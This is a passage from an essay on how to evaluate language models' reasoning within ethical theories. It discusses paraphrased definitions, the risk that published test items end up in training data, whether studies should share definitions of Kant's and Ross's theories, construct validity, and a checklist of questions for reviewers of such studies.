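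People's time is the larger expense. Someone has to write the definitions, check that the paraphrases are equivalent and prepare scoring criteria for each version of a theory. Kilov and colleagues recruited 590 people just to compare answers to the 12 published scenarios in *Discerning What Matters*. A researcher without these resources can still publish a useful result by drawing a weaker conclusion. A study with one definition and no paraphrases belongs in the first row of the table, and that is fine if its title and abstract claim no more than that row supports.

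### Models that have seen the test

Publishing paraphrases could also make them less useful for testing later models, because developers may train those models on them. A model that learns a published definition of Kant's theory may simply understand Kant better. But if it learns the scenarios along with the scoring criteria, its score will overstate how well it reasons about new cases. It might also become consistent across the published paraphrases while remaining sensitive to other paraphrases.

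Withholding the prompts would be worse than risking that models learn them, because readers couldn't tell whether a definition was fair. Researchers can publish everything behind a reported result and write new paraphrases and scenarios for the next study. Comparing a model's results on old and new paraphrases of the same definition would also give some indication of whether it had learned the old ones.

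Generating new material is becoming easier. For *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 write 4,532 moral scenarios and selected 1,000. They then compared the morally relevant features that eight models listed with and without added distractions, such as an unrelated story or irrelevant details. The number of features often changed, but their content stayed similar. This result is more optimistic than the one from the 12 new scenarios in the earlier study.

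The method needs no human or model to grade the answers, so it is easy to repeat with new cases. But a model that listed the same stock features for every case would also score well on stability. The researchers rely on earlier studies for evidence that models do well on the versions without distractions. A framework study that generated its own scenarios would need its own evidence of this, for instance from changes that should alter the verdict under the theory being tested.

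### One shared definition or several

If every research group words Kant's theory in its own way, nobody can tell whether two papers' results differ because of the models or because of the wording. The simplest remedy is for everyone to use the same definition, which would make results comparable between papers and over time. It would also remove one of the choices that can lead researchers to a favourable result.

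It could also spread a mistake to every study. If every study adopted *MoReBench*'s definition of Kant's theory, which leaves out his ranking of duties, a model that weighed duties the way Ross did could score well as a Kantian in all of them, and their agreement would look like confirmation. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) calls reliability "necessary but insufficient", because a benchmark can keep producing the same score while covering too little of what it is supposed to measure.

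*Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 papers on language-model benchmarks. According to *EvalSafetyGap*'s summary, many of the benchmarks had contested or unclear definitions of what they measured, and only 16 per cent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two kinds of evidence, both from measurement theory, that a test measures what it should. Convergent validity means that different measures of the same thing agree, and discriminant validity means that measures of different things can be distinguished. A test of utilitarian leanings should therefore agree with other signs of impartial concern for everyone's welfare, and should not mainly track a tolerance for wrongdoing. Among the people Kahane and colleagues studied, sacrificial dilemmas did badly on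 both. Standardising the dilemmas' wording would have made the results more consistent without fixing either problem.

A shared set of definitions keeps results mostly comparable across studies. For deontology, the set might contain Kant's theory, Ross's theory and threshold deontology, each with several checked paraphrases and its own scoring criteria. Every study could include the same reference definition so that readers can compare papers. Studies that draw conclusions about deontology as a whole would use the full set and report results for each version separately.

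Someone would have to decide which definitions belong in the set. Philosophers could vote, as Feuerriegel and colleagues' panel did, but on whether each definition is defensible rather than which is best. Kantians and followers of Ross could then accept each other's definitions without giving up their own views. A vote might still exclude an unpopular theory, and panel members may share blind spots, so the set would need regular revision and version numbers.

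A set of definitions also gives researchers back some freedom to select results, unless they report results for every definition or name their choice in advance. A single fixed definition takes less work and is enough for tracking one model from month to month. A shared set is worth the extra work when researchers want to draw conclusions about how well models reason within a theory.

### Questions for a reviewer

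1. Does the paper include every prompt in full, with the system prompt and the scorer's instructions?
2. Which version of each theory did the researchers use, and why that one?
3. Did people who hadn't seen the model's answers check that the paraphrases mean the same?
4. Did anything besides the framework wording change between conditions, such as the question, the length or the position of the instructions?
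5. Are the results available separately for each version and paraphrase?
6. How many answers were refusals, and how did the researchers count them?
7. On what dates did they collect the answers, and from which model version and system fingerprint?
8. Which prompts, models and scoring rules did they try and then drop?
9. If they used only one definition of a theory, do the title and abstract make that clear?
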